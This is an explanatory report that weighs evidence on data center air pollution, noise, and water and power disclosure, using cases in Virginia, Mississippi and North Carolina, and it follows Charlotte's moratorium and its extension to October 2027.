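In March 2026, Virginia DEQ began measuring the air in "Data Center Alley", the part of Loudoun County with the densest cluster of data centers. Its *Data Center Air Quality Analysis* (2026) reports that small sensors recorded average nitrogen dioxide levels between 2.4 and 5.6 parts per billion (ppb) through early August. At every site, 98% of hourly readings were below 20 ppb. These readings are well below the federal one-hour limit of 100 ppb, although that limit applies to the worst hour of each day and is averaged over three years. Carbon monoxide was also far below its limit.

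These results are good evidence that the air in Data Center Alley met the nitrogen dioxide standard by a wide margin in those months. They can't show how much of the nitrogen dioxide came from data centers, because cars, trucks, aircraft and generators all emit it. The two highest averages were at Dulles Airport and Sterling Middle School, but the Sterling sensor started only in June, so its average is hard to compare with those from sites that have readings from March.

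To distinguish generator emissions from traffic emissions, DEQ would need to know when nearby generators ran and which way the wind was blowing. A generator that runs for half an hour a month barely changes a five-month average, even if it causes a brief spike nearby.

The sensors also have limited accuracy. Virginia DEQ placed two of them, one after the other, beside a regulatory monitor at Broad Run High School. One sensor's readings accounted for 49% of the variation in the monitor's nitrogen dioxide readings, and the other's accounted for 17%. The monitor generally read higher than the sensors. Envirotech Online, a trade publication, had described "good alignment" between the sensors and the monitor, but DEQ's August figures do not support that. If the sensors detect high levels somewhere, DEQ plans to send a mobile station with more accurate instruments, according to its *Data Center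 Air Monitoring Project*.

Satellites were more useful at Southaven because the turbines were new, large and running all day. Qiang and colleagues compared nitrogen dioxide near the turbines in 2026 with the same hours and dates in the two previous years, and subtracted the level in surrounding areas with similar land use and traffic. From April to July, nitrogen dioxide in the air column above the site rose by about 49% of its earlier average. The increase grew as the operator added turbines, and extended downwind. The combined emissions of two nearby power plants would have had to be about 75 times as high to cause this increase.

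That fairly convincingly rules out traffic as the main cause. However, a satellite measures all the gas between the ground and the top of the lower atmosphere, not what people breathe. The area with the largest increase has no regulatory nitrogen dioxide monitor. About 116,000 people live there, two thirds of them in Tennessee.

### "200 to 600 times" more than gas plants

South Coast AQMD, the air regulator for the Los Angeles area, states in its *Fact Sheet on Emergency Backup Generators* that diesel generators emit 200 to 600 times more NOx per unit of electricity than gas plants that are new or have pollution controls. Han and colleagues repeat the claim with both qualifications, but it is false without them as a comparison of yearly totals.

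The figures for Virginia and Southaven show how much the answer depends on the equipment.

| Source of electricity | NOx per megawatt-hour (kg) | How many times more a Tier 2 diesel engine emits |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel engine at the Tier 2 limit | 6.4 | — |
| Diesel engine at the Tier 4 limit | 0.67 | 10 |
| Southaven turbines without SCR | 0.46 | 14 |
| Power plants that meet added demand on the Southaven area's grid | 0.18 | 36 |
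| Southaven turbines with SCR | 0.04 | 160 |
| Vantage turbines with SCR, at the highest tested three-hour rate | 0.027 | 240 |

The last row assumes that Vantage's turbine was at full power during the test. Compared with these very clean turbines, a Tier 2 engine's emissions reach the bottom of the "200 to 600" range. A Tier 4 engine emits only about 25 times as much as these turbines, and about 1.5 times as much as a Southaven turbine without SCR.

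### "$300 million a year" in health damage

The claim that backup generators in Virginia cause nearly $300 million a year in health damage also comes from Han and colleagues. They added up the permitted emissions of data centers in northern Virginia, about 13,000 tons of NOx and 600 tons of fine particles a year, and assumed that the generators actually emit 10% of that. They then used COBRA, an EPA model that estimates where pollution travels, how many illnesses and deaths it causes, and what they cost.

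The result was 13 to 19 deaths, 14,000 cases of asthma symptoms and $220 million to $300 million in costs a year, so "nearly $300 million" is the top of the range. Most of the harm falls in Virginia and nearby states. Han and colleagues say they chose a share well below the maximum because the engines don't usually run for long. They say the cost would be ten times as high at full permitted emissions.

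The estimated cost rises in proportion to the share of permitted emissions that the generators are assumed to emit. If they emitted 5% of the permitted level, for example, the estimate would fall to between $110 million and $150 million.

Virginia DEQ has criticized this kind of estimate in a different study, which the Piedmont Environmental Council commissioned on Vantage's VA2 campus. That study used the site's maximum permitted emissions, but the site's actual NOx emissions in 2025 were 47% of the limit. DEQ also said COBRA is a screening tool for regional and national policy and should not be used for a single site. It added that the health effects of small increases in fine particles are uncertain where the air already meets the federal standard.

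The objection about permitted emissions is strong against the Vantage study but much weaker against Han and colleagues, who counted only 10% of the permitted total. They also modeled thousands of generators across several counties, which is closer to COBRA's intended use.

DEQ's claim that the Vantage health estimates are at least ten times too high is weakly supported. DEQ multiplied the ratio of permitted to actual emissions, about two, by a factor of five that it found when it compared a different model, InMAP, with its preferred one. That comparison covered only one location, near another project. DEQ also says it has no expertise in evaluating health impact studies.

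Still, health models can differ by a lot. Qiang and colleagues used InMAP for the Southaven turbines and estimated 4.4 deaths a year, or one for every 480 tons of NOx. Han and colleagues' estimate works out to one death for every 70 to 100 tons. Some of the gap is real, because northern Virginia's generators have more people nearby and Han and colleagues counted the soot that engines emit directly, while Qiang and colleagues counted only the particles that form from NOx. Qiang and colleagues' estimate also nearly doubled when they used a newer study of how particles affect death rates.

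## Noise from cooling equipment and generators

Generators are some of the loudest machines at a data center, but they rarely run. Neighbors complain mostly about the cooling equipment, which runs day and night. At homes near data centers in northern Virginia, residents and county staff have usually measured 40 to 65 decibels outdoors, well below the 80 in the Lysander petition. Many of those readings were within the local limit, yet people living there reported losing sleep. Noise within the limit can still disturb sleep, partly because the usual way of measuring noise gives less weight to low-pitched hums.

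### Why a hum can pass the limit

The decibel scale is logarithmic. Doubling the sound energy adds 3 decibels, a change most people barely notice. Ten times the energy adds 10 decibels and sounds about twice as loud, according to Fairfax County's *Noise Report*.

Most noise limits are in dBA, a decibel scale that gives less weight to low pitches because people hear them poorly. Tommy Turner (2026) writes in *The thousand-dollar line*, a commentary on Virginia's noise rules, that the scale subtracts about 39 decibels at 31.5 hertz, a deep rumble.

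Walls block high-pitched sound better than low-pitched sound, so most of the noise that remains indoors is low-pitched. Nelson Acoustics' *Prince William County Noise Ordinance Update* (2025), a consultant's memo to a Virginia county, estimates that a wood-frame house with its windows open two inches blocks 25 decibels at 1,000 hertz but only 15 at 63 hertz.

A 63-hertz hum that measures 70 decibels outside a house would measure 44 dBA, because the dBA scale subtracts 26 decibels at that pitch. That is far below a limit of 55 dBA. If the house blocks 15 decibels, 55 would remain in the bedroom. An average young adult can hear that pitch at about 37 decibels, so the hum would be obvious in a quiet room. It would still measure only 29 dBA, just under the 30 dBA maximum that the World Health Organization recommends for sleep.

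A limit of 55 dBA is also high for a sound that lasts all night. The memo estimates that steady equipment noise at that level, with moderate bass, would leave 40% of suburban residents "highly annoyed" at first and 25% in the long run. These percentages come from a general standard for community noise, not from surveys near data centers.

Some campaigners also blame infrasound, which is below 20 hertz and too low for most people to hear. A flyer that May from NCEJN (2026), an environmental justice group in North Carolina, listed heart risks and hearing damage among infrasound's possible effects. But Nelson Acoustics had not observed significant noise from mechanical equipment below the band centered on 31.5 hertz. The evidence from Prince William therefore suggests an audible hum.

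### Fans, generators and power plants

Amazon's Tanner Way campus, near Manassas, Virginia, has 424 exhaust fans and 88 diesel generators, according to *AWS Data Center (Tanner Way) Impacts on Great Oak* (Browne, 2024). Dale Browne lives in Great Oak, a subdivision whose nearest homes are 600 feet from the campus. Other data centers have chillers, which are refrigeration machines with compressors and fans.

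Each generator may run only a few hours a year, but neighbors hear every generator on the site. If Amazon tests each of the 88 once a month, it will average about four tests per working day. On the same schedule, its 588 generators in Richmond County, North Carolina, would average 28. A large generator can exceed 100 dBA close up, though Linn Valley's *Noise & Infrasound*, the city's answers to residents, points out that the noise is not that loud at a home.

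On-site power plants can be as loud as the data center or louder, according to the Acoustical Society of America's *Helping Noisy Data Centers Fit Into Residential Neighborhoods* (2025). In DC Bar's *Data Center Boom*, a neighbor of Vantage's gas-powered campus in Loudoun County described a high-pitched whine followed by a lower sound. In Southaven, Mississippi, residents compared the plant that powers xAI's data centers to an airplane hovering over their homes, according to Planetizen's *'I can't live in this'* (2026). Neither account includes sound readings. A campus that buys its power from the grid would not have noise from an on-site power plant.

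Cryptocurrency mines are also a separate case, because many cool their machines with small, fast fans that blow straight outdoors. Jean reported that at the May 18 hearing in Cheyenne, Ben Marley said he could hear a mine from a mile and a half away when he put his "one good ear" to the pillow. That is possible on a quiet night, but his account is poor evidence about noise from the data centers the council was considering.

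### How sound falls with distance

Sound from a single machine spreads in all directions and drops about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A hypothetical fan that measures 75 dBA at 10 feet would measure about 39 dBA at 640 feet, six doublings away.

Noise from a long row of fans fades more slowly, by only about 3 decibels per doubling of distance for a listener who is close compared with the length of the row. If the row were long enough, noise that measured 75 dBA at 10 feet could still measure 57 dBA at 640 feet. A reviewer of a data center proposed in Warrenton, Virginia, used an intermediate rate of about 4.5 decibels per doubling, in a comment quoted by the consultants Polysonics.

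The decibel level rises slowly as fans are added. Two equally loud fans are 3 decibels louder than one, ten are 10 decibels louder, and a hundred are 20 decibels louder. If 424 of the hypothetical fans were all 640 feet from a house, their combined noise there would measure 65 dBA.

The same arithmetic applies to whole buildings. Browne (2025) wrote in *Great Oak Status*, a set of slides for a county advisory group, that each additional data center adds 3 decibels. A second data center does add 3 decibels if it is as loud and as close as the first, but a third would add only 1.8. Browne counted 25 data centers built or planned around Great Oak, including Tanner Way's four. Going from 4 equally loud and close buildings to 25 would add 8 decibels, but the increase here would probably be smaller because most of the others are farther away.

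Walls and hills can make these rules inaccurate. On a visit to Great Oak, Nelson Acoustics (2025) found that at greater distances the hum was easier to distinguish from traffic noise, probably because the walls around the edge of the roof shielded the closest homes.

### Readings at homes in northern Virginia

Great Oak has the longest record. Residents began measuring in July 2022 and had taken more than 1,600 readings by October 2024.

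| Place and distance | When | Who measured | Outdoor level | Local limit, day/night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Oak, from 600 feet | Before new fans, 2022–2023 | Residents | 58–65 dBA | 60/55 dBA |
| Great Oak, from 600 feet | After new fans, 2023 | Residents | 48–55 dBA | 60/55 dBA |
| Great Oak, from 600 feet | October 2024 | Residents | 46–58 dBA, average about 51 | 60/55 dBA |
| Sites with complaints, Fairfax and Loudoun counties | Before December 2024 | County staff | 40–59 dBA | Mostly 55 or 60 dBA |
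| Heritage Hunt, for comparison | 2025 | A resident | 38–40 dB by day, 32–35 at night | 60/55 dBA |

The readings in Fairfax and Loudoun come from JLARC, the audit agency that also examined Virginia's electric rates. The Heritage Hunt readings come from an advisory group member's comments, recorded in Prince William County (2025). Heritage Hunt, a neighborhood in Prince William, has less background noise than the other sites. A steady 50 dBA would be legal there at night but at least 15 decibels above what residents were used to. Nelson Acoustics associates an increase of 5 decibels with widespread complaints.

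From August 2023 to April 2024, after Amazon had replaced the fans, 51% of the night readings and 14% of the day readings from the residents' meters in Great Oak were above the limit. Browne labeled these readings violations, but the meters recorded all sound, including traffic and trains, so they couldn't show how much came from Amazon. The residents also changed meters during that period.

The county hired a consultant to separate the noise sources. Nelson (2025), in *Great Oaks Sound Monitoring*, measured sound with two meters at a time for about four and a half days in late April 2025. The dBA level rose and fell with traffic and was almost the same at both meters, so he concluded that the noise came from traffic. A loud tone before dawn reportedly came from a train yard.

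Low-frequency noise, however, was stronger near the data center and did not always rise and fall with traffic. Nelson estimated that the data center raised it by 2 to 4 decibels. He also found a constant tone at 55 hertz, which averaged about 51 decibels outside and perhaps 39 inside, and considered it "likely audible indoors" and potentially annoying. The indoor level is close to the limit of hearing at that pitch, so one person in a house might hear the tone and another might not.

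He expected the noise indoors to be tolerable by day and borderline at night. He also suggested that years of louder noise may have made residents more sensitive to the noise that remained, which may be right. A few days in mild April weather can't show how the site sounds in a July heat wave, when the fans work hardest.

Some of the noise may also come and go. At about 4 a.m. on October 23, 2024, a Great Oak resident with his window open measured 54.2 dBA while a droning noise drowned out the nearby parkway. At 4:23 the level fell to between 47 and 49 dBA and he could hear the traffic again, so the droning probably wasn't traffic. His readings don't show which machine made it.

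Chandler, Arizona, is another well-known case, though there is less evidence for it. TechRadar reported that residents of the Brittany Heights neighborhood tried earplugs and noise-canceling headphones to block the hum of a data center built in 2014, but it gave no sound levels.

### The claims made in May

NCEJN's flyer put cooling systems at 85 to 95 dBA. Like the Lysander petition, which cited 80 decibels, it gave no distance, so the range is little help in judging what a neighbor would hear. A machine that produces 90 dBA at 10 feet would produce 54 dBA at 640 feet. To reach 80 dBA at 640 feet, it would have to produce 116 dBA at 10 feet. The flyer's and petition's figures are believable beside the equipment, but none of the readings in the table comes near them.

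The business side has overstated its case too. NC Chamber's *Cutting Through the Noise on Data Centers* (2026) cites JLARC's study to warn against noise "claims that don't hold up". JLARC did find that the noise was too quiet to damage neighbors' hearing and rarely broke local rules, and that only about 10% of Virginia's data center sites had drawn noise complaints. But it took the complaints seriously and recommended that localities keep constant low-frequency noise out of residential areas.

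Developers usually rely on computer models because they can't measure a data center's noise before it is built. For the Warrenton project, Polysonics used the manufacturer's sound data for the cooling equipment and measured only the existing background noise. This method is reasonable, but the forecast depends on the developer installing the same equipment and on the equipment performing as advertised.

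Checking how much noise a data center adds after it opens requires good measurements from before construction. For a proposed data center called Project Tango, Jacobs (2026) measured averages of roughly 40 to 60 dBA over several days beside a planned neighbor's property. A reading of 55 dBA there after the site opens could come mostly from the data center or almost entirely from other sources.

According to Turner, no Virginia locality requires developers to take such baseline measurements. Great Oak residents began measuring only after the noise started, and neither Browne nor Nelson compares the readings with a forecast from before Tanner Way opened. The Great Oak record therefore can't show whether developers' models are accurate. Charlotte could still get a baseline for PowerHouse if someone measures the sound around the site before its first building opens.

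### Fixes at Great Oak

Amazon first put shrouds around the rooftop fans, which reduced the noise by only about 1 dBA. It then replaced the fan blades and motors, added bands to control the airflow and changed the control software. That took 11 months and cut the level by about 10 dBA, so the neighborhood sounded roughly half as loud. The noise from the fans may have fallen by more than 10 dBA, because traffic noise limits how low the readings can go.

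In October 2024, Amazon finished adding sound-absorbing material behind the air intakes of three buildings. It had promised to change the character of the noise, but not to lower its dBA level. One resident thought the work had made the noise inside his house worse. Another household had spent more than $20,000 on new windows that didn't solve the problem, perhaps because bass was coming through the walls. Residents were still complaining to the county in June 2025, according to Potomac Local's *Data Center Noise Still Shakes Homes in Great Oak* (2025).

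Of these fixes, only the fan replacement has a large measured benefit. JLARC reports that residents of Brook Haven, in Loudoun County, also noticed an improvement after a data center there made changes, but gives no before-and-after readings. Companies told JLARC that reducing noise once a building is running can be difficult and expensive, which is a good reason to choose quiet fans at the start.

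### Limits that count low frequencies

A limit in dBC would cover much of the low-pitched noise that a dBA limit misses, because dBC subtracts very little from low pitches. The 70-decibel hum that reads 44 dBA would read about 69 dBC. In Great Oak, dBC readings averaged 15.2 decibels above dBA readings. Another approach is to set separate limits for different ranges of pitches, called octave bands.

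| Rule or proposal | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Prince William's older limit | 60 dBA | 55 dBA |
| Prince William, draft of January 2025 | 52 dBA and 65 dBC | 47 dBA and 60 dBC |
| Nelson Acoustics' octave-band proposal, converted to dBA | 48 dBA | 43 dBA |
| Divide County, North Dakota | 50 dBA | 45 dBA |
| Vermont draft bill, May 2026 | 42 dBA | 39 dBA |

The January draft is from Prince William County (2025), the North Dakota limits are from the AI Now Institute's *Set Permissible Noise Levels*, and the Vermont figures are from the Vermont Legislature's *H.727* (2026).

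Turner writes that Prince William's staff raised all of the consultants' octave-band values by 6 decibels, and the county later made the values advisory. Occoquan District's *Boddye’s Noise Ordinance Revisions Offer Balance and Accountability*, a supervisor's defense of the final ordinance, says it still protects residents better than the old dBA standard and that staff can use octave bands to find the source of a noise.

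Prince William County began enforcing its new rules for steady hums on May 1, 2026. Its inspectors carry meters that measure dBA, dBC and narrow frequency bands, and aim to arrive within 48 to 72 hours of a complaint, according to the county's *Steady Tonal Noise*. That delay shouldn't matter for a constant hum, but an inspector would probably miss one that stops after half an hour.

Charlotte's rules are much less suited to data centers. The City of Charlotte's *Noise Ordinances* page deals mainly with outdoor music and amplified sound at businesses. An older version of the city code (City of Charlotte, 1997) treated mechanical noise above 60 dBA at the nearest complainant's property line as probable cause for a violation, at any hour. The city has since amended its noise ordinance, so that limit may be out of date. The 60 dBA rule was 5 decibels looser at night than Prince William's old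 limit and had no separate test for low frequencies. Measured in dBA, the 70-decibel hum would have been 16 decibels below Charlotte's limit.

The City of Charlotte cited noise as one reason for the moratorium and plans to hire a consultant to draft detailed requirements. Unlike new zoning rules, a general noise ordinance can usually apply to approved projects and buildings already in operation, so a nighttime limit in dBC may be the council's best chance to control the hum from PowerHouse and Digital Realty's Moores Chapel campus.

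## Who holds the meter data and who may see it

Utilities already measure most of what people argued about in May. They meter the water and electricity of every data center they serve for billing, but the public usually can't see either record in North Carolina. Hardly anyone keeps a continuous record of noise.

| Quantity | Who measures it | How often | Who can see the record |
|---|---|---|---|
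| Water | The water utility | Usually monthly, though electronic meters can record more often | The utility and the customer, in North Carolina |
| Electricity | The electric utility | Usually every 15 to 30 minutes for a large customer | The utility and the customer |
| Generator hours | The operator, usually from an hour meter on the engine | Whenever the engine runs | The operator, and the air regulator if it asks or the permit requires a report |
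| Noise | Inspectors and some residents | Mostly after complaints | Varies, though residents can publish their own readings |

How often someone reads the meter matters as much as who can see the reading. Charlotte's estimate of 1.2 million gallons is for a single hot day, and a monthly water bill would not show that day's use separately.

Generator records can also omit running hours, the most useful number. Virginia's regulator published a year of emissions from Vantage's diesel engines in tons, so the hours had to be estimated. In Charlotte, a resident would have to ask Mecklenburg County for any reports, because the county issues the air permits.

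### Why the records are hard to get

A reporter for WSOC-TV's *Data centers are coming to towns but what's the cost?* asked the utilities that serve the Charlotte region's largest data centers how much those centers use, but the utilities declined to give specifics. According to the station, North Carolina's public records law does not cover water use.

Household bills can show when a family is away, which is a decent reason to keep them private. That reason is much weaker for a hyperscale campus. An exemption from public records law usually lets a utility refuse a request but doesn't forbid it to publish a combined total. Hillsboro, Oregon, published one for about 14 sites. A total gives less privacy when there are only two large customers, because each could subtract its own use and learn the other's.

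Nondisclosure agreements between AI companies and local governments also often limit what a state can find out about data centers, according to *Data Centers Policy Options* (2026) by NCEL, a network of state legislators who work on environmental issues. A developer may want secrecy while it is choosing a site, so that competitors and landowners don't learn its plans, but that doesn't justify a town withholding information about water use once the site is running.

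Companies also argue that water and power figures are proprietary, Inside Climate News reported in 2025. The argument is somewhat persuasive for electricity, because a rival could use a data center's hourly load to estimate how much computing equipment it has and how busy that equipment is. A yearly water total reveals far less, because it also depends on the weather and the cooling system.

Google's practice weakens the case for keeping annual water use secret. Google reported that its data center in Lenoir, North Carolina, consumed 327 million gallons in 2024, or about 900,000 gallons a day. It has also kept expanding in The Dalles, Oregon, where its yearly use is public. Amazon answered WSOC-TV with a statement about its efficiency, and Apple did not answer. Amazon publishes a worldwide water total, but Richmond County residents can't use it to learn about the campus near Hamlet.

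Brandon Jones, the Catawba Riverkeeper, told the station that companies should at least disclose how much water and energy they use, so communities can compare data centers with other uses of the same resources. Antoinette Mingo, who lives near PowerHouse, told Axios in May that she didn't think Duke Energy or the builders had been transparent about the effects on communities.

Without meter readings, people rely on estimates that may be much less accurate. Inside Climate News cited a warning that hyperscale data centers around the Great Lakes could use up to 365 million gallons a year. That is exactly 1 million gallons a day, so someone may have multiplied a daily maximum by 365.

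### Federal surveys and a federal bill

In March 2026, EIA (2026) launched three voluntary pilot surveys of energy use at data centers. It identified 196 companies with sites in Texas, Washington state, and the northern Virginia and Washington, D.C., area, and planned to ask each about at least one site. Topics include electricity use and energy sources. If most companies report on only one site, the pilots will test the questionnaire but won't show total data center energy use for any state.

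Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked for a mandatory survey. EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, replied that the agency planned to develop one, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The pilots were due to end in September, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group. In his letter, Abbey also described a second round covering at least three more states. The mandatory survey must go through public comment as well, so national results are probably a long way off. Charlotte was not in the first round of pilots.

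A bill in the U.S. Congress would require yearly energy and water reports to the state for each data center with a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts. Reporting would start within a year of the bill becoming law. PowerHouse and Digital Realty's Moores Chapel campus would be large enough, but Digital Realty's city-center project and American Tower's Hood Road project would not.

The public would see much less than the state would. According to PolicyRisk's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026*, a summary of the bill, the yearly federal report would give regional totals and leave out proprietary information. Affected local governments could ask for the state reports. Charlotte's staff might then learn how much water PowerHouse used, but PowerHouse's neighbors still couldn't.

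### State reporting rules

State measures differ mainly in who receives the figures and whether the figures are measured or forecast. The table draws on NCEL, Inside Climate News, the Colorado General Assembly and Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting*.

| Measure | Stage | What it covers | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska LB 1010 | Enacted in 2026 | Water and energy use | A state department and a legislative committee | Every year |
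| Minnesota HF 16 | Enacted in 2025 | Projected water use | A state agency | Before an application |
| Virginia SB 94 | Enacted in 2026 | Site and utility impact assessments | Required for local approval | Before approval |
| Washington HB 2515 | Bill | Water use, including daily amounts and peaks | Department of Ecology | By March 31 each year |
| Colorado bill | Bill | Electricity and water use | A state department, which would publish a compiled report | Every year, starting by June 30, 2028 |
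| New Jersey bill | Proposed by 2025 | Energy and water use | — | Every quarter |
| Georgia SB 421 | Introduced in 2026 | Would ban local nondisclosure agreements that hide electricity or water use | — | — |

Washington's bill would do the most to settle an argument like the one over PowerHouse, because it calls for daily quantities. Colorado's bill provides for publication, but only of annual consumption, which can't show whether a site strained the pipes in July. Minnesota's law helps an agency plan for a new site, but the agency would still need later meter readings to check the projection.

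Georgia's bill would instead stop a local government from signing away its ability to release figures it already has. It wouldn't require anyone to measure or report anything.

### The bill awaiting New York's governor

On December 2, a bill with strict new rules for data centers was on its way to Governor Kathy Hochul (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). Once the legislature delivers it, Hochul has 10 days to sign it, veto it, or sign it on the condition that legislators agree to changes (Greenberg Traurig, *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium Bill*).

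In July, Hochul issued an executive order pausing state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers using at least 50 megawatts. In September, she announced transparency, safety and incident-reporting requirements for developers and operators, according to *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026).

The bill would pause state permits for a year for data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. It would also order the state's environmental department to write a detailed report on data centers. In the version introduced on June 1, the New York State Senate's *Responsible data center development act* (2026), the report must cover:

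- average and peak electric load, and the amount of electricity used
- water withdrawn, discharged and evaporated, with a daily rate of consumption
- the types and amounts of air pollution from each data center
- noise from each data center, at regular intervals from the property line out to half a mile.

The noise requirement is unusually good because it would give distances, which the Lysander petition's figure of 80 decibels lacked. The bill asks for air pollution and noise from "each data center", but its wording for water and electricity is looser, such as the amount used "by data centers within the state". The department could arguably meet the water and electricity requirements with statewide totals.

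The department would have to post a draft online, take comments for at least 120 days, and issue the final report within 18 months of the bill becoming law. If Hochul signed it this December, the deadline would be June 2028. The bill requires this report only once and would not make operators publish their water and power use every year. A separate proposal, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S6394A* (2025), would require annual disclosure, but the Senate's website lists it as in committee.

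Lysander could learn a data center's projected energy and water use sooner. Before the state approved a permit for a large data center, the developer would have to hold a hearing in a host community, with 30 days' notice, and explain those projections in detail. Residents could then debate the developer's forecast for that site instead of the petition's general range.

### What Charlotte did with its pause

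When Charlotte's council approved the moratorium in June, Victoria Watlington hoped it would help everyone agree on the facts. A week earlier, the city had told council members that an environmental consultant would do independent research and make recommendations. The city also set up a staff group, led by chief sustainability officer Heather Bolick, that included planners, lawyers, county health and sustainability staff, and Charlotte Water.

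Charlotte Water's place in the group matters because the city owns the utility. City staff should be able to find out how much water Charlotte's existing data centers use, even if the records law lets the utility withhold those figures from reporters. Electricity use is harder to find out because Duke Energy holds those records.

On July 9, a focus group met with technical experts. Its 19 listed members included Jones, Craig Reynolds, and a vice president of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group. Nobody on the list was from Duke, Digital Realty or PowerHouse's developer, the companies with the most relevant figures.

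The staff presentation on August 3 mostly described impacts in general terms. It said that data centers "can consume substantial direct and indirect water resources", without giving an amount. Its most relevant proposal, which the City of Charlotte listed as "under evaluation", was to require ongoing reports of water use. The city could also require water, energy and noise plans from applicants, but these would contain more forecasts, and staff would probably need outside experts to review them. Ongoing reports would show whether the forecasts were accurate.

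A 20-member task force then began meeting to recommend policies. According to Govly's summary, its members heard that legal constraints prevent the city from limiting data centers' water use. If the city can't set a limit, a public record of each site's use may be one of its few ways to pressure an operator.

The city also worked with the World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organization. WRI's report covers the known effects of data centers and how other local governments have responded to them. According to the City of Charlotte, the report includes some assessment of environmental effects specific to Charlotte but makes no direct recommendations for the city's rules. If WRI was the consultant that staff promised in June, the council received the promised research without the recommendations.

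The city's main public summaries give no sign that staff obtained metered figures from existing data centers. The August slides and the city's question-and-answer page, last updated on October 28, contain none. Neither document revises the May estimate of 1.2 million gallons a day or explains how staff arrived at it. WRI's Charlotte assessment would be the natural place for such figures, but the city's description of it mentions none.

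### The extension to October 2027

In August, the city planned to post a draft policy and hold a hearing on it before the moratorium ended, according to the City of Charlotte's *City Outlines Data Center Engagement Opportunities for Community* (2026). By September 8, staff wanted up to nine more months to work on air pollution monitoring and noise limits, among other things, according to WFAE's *Charlotte could extend data center moratorium by nine months* (2026). The task force wanted to change all the rules at once because piecemeal changes could lead to more moratoriums and leave businesses uncertain, according to WSOC-TV's *Committee recommends longer pause on Charlotte data center approvals*.

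State law lets a city extend a moratorium only if it shows a good-faith effort and new facts and conditions that justify more time. Charlotte said it needed to study WRI's research and consider rules such as cooling standards and "capacity verification", according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council eyes data center moratorium extension* (2026). The article doesn't define the term, but checking the power a site can draw against what its developer stated would be useful.

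On October 26, the Charlotte City Council voted unanimously to extend the moratorium to October 18, 2027. Council member Kimberly Owens said the council had no other option, according to *Charlotte extends its data center moratorium for 11 months* (Turner, 2026). Members were also waiting for the state legislature, according to *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (WSOC-TV, 2026). Legislators were considering a two-year statewide moratorium. A 2024 state law stops local governments from reducing what property owners may build without the owners' consent.

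The main opposition came from construction workers, some of whom asked the council at an October 12 hearing to lift the pause. Council members said labor unions had told them the pause was keeping workers from new jobs. Jessica Wilson, a union electrician, said data center work had let her buy a house and pay off debt, according to WSOC-TV's *City Council plans to vote on whether to extend data center pause* (2026). Data center jobs typically last 18 to 24 months, so electricians regularly need new projects. But Wilson shared some of the neighbors' concerns and didn't want to build anything that would hurt her child or community.

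The lost work that the unions object to is hard to measure. The moratorium paused only one small project on the city's June list, so most of the loss would come from projects that developers would otherwise have proposed. City staff said in August that they were tracking inquiries and attempted applications, and they could publish a count of these.

In an October poll that WSOC-TV cited, 43% of North Carolina adults wanted to encourage data centers or allow them if companies paid the full cost of energy, water and infrastructure, while 42% wanted a temporary pause or opposed more development. Even people in the first group would need good records to know whether companies were paying the full cost.

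### Collecting data during a pause

Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a moratorium works only if officials use the time to gather data, increase transparency, and bring together legislators, companies and residents. It notes that estimates of data centers' effects vary greatly because analysts can't see companies' own data. A moratorium won't give analysts access to that data unless someone requests the records.

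By this standard, Charlotte's first five months look weak on measurement and better on public involvement. The city held six public sessions and brought residents and industry representatives together. But the pause covered a hot, dry summer, when daily readings from existing data centers would have been especially informative. Charlotte Water may have kept those readings, and if so, staff could still use them.

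PowerHouse's first building is due to open in spring 2027, so Charlotte Water could have a summer of daily readings from it before the extended moratorium ends. If the operator or Duke also provided the building's electricity use for the same days, staff could calculate its water use in gallons per megawatt-hour and replace the May estimate with a figure based on measured use.
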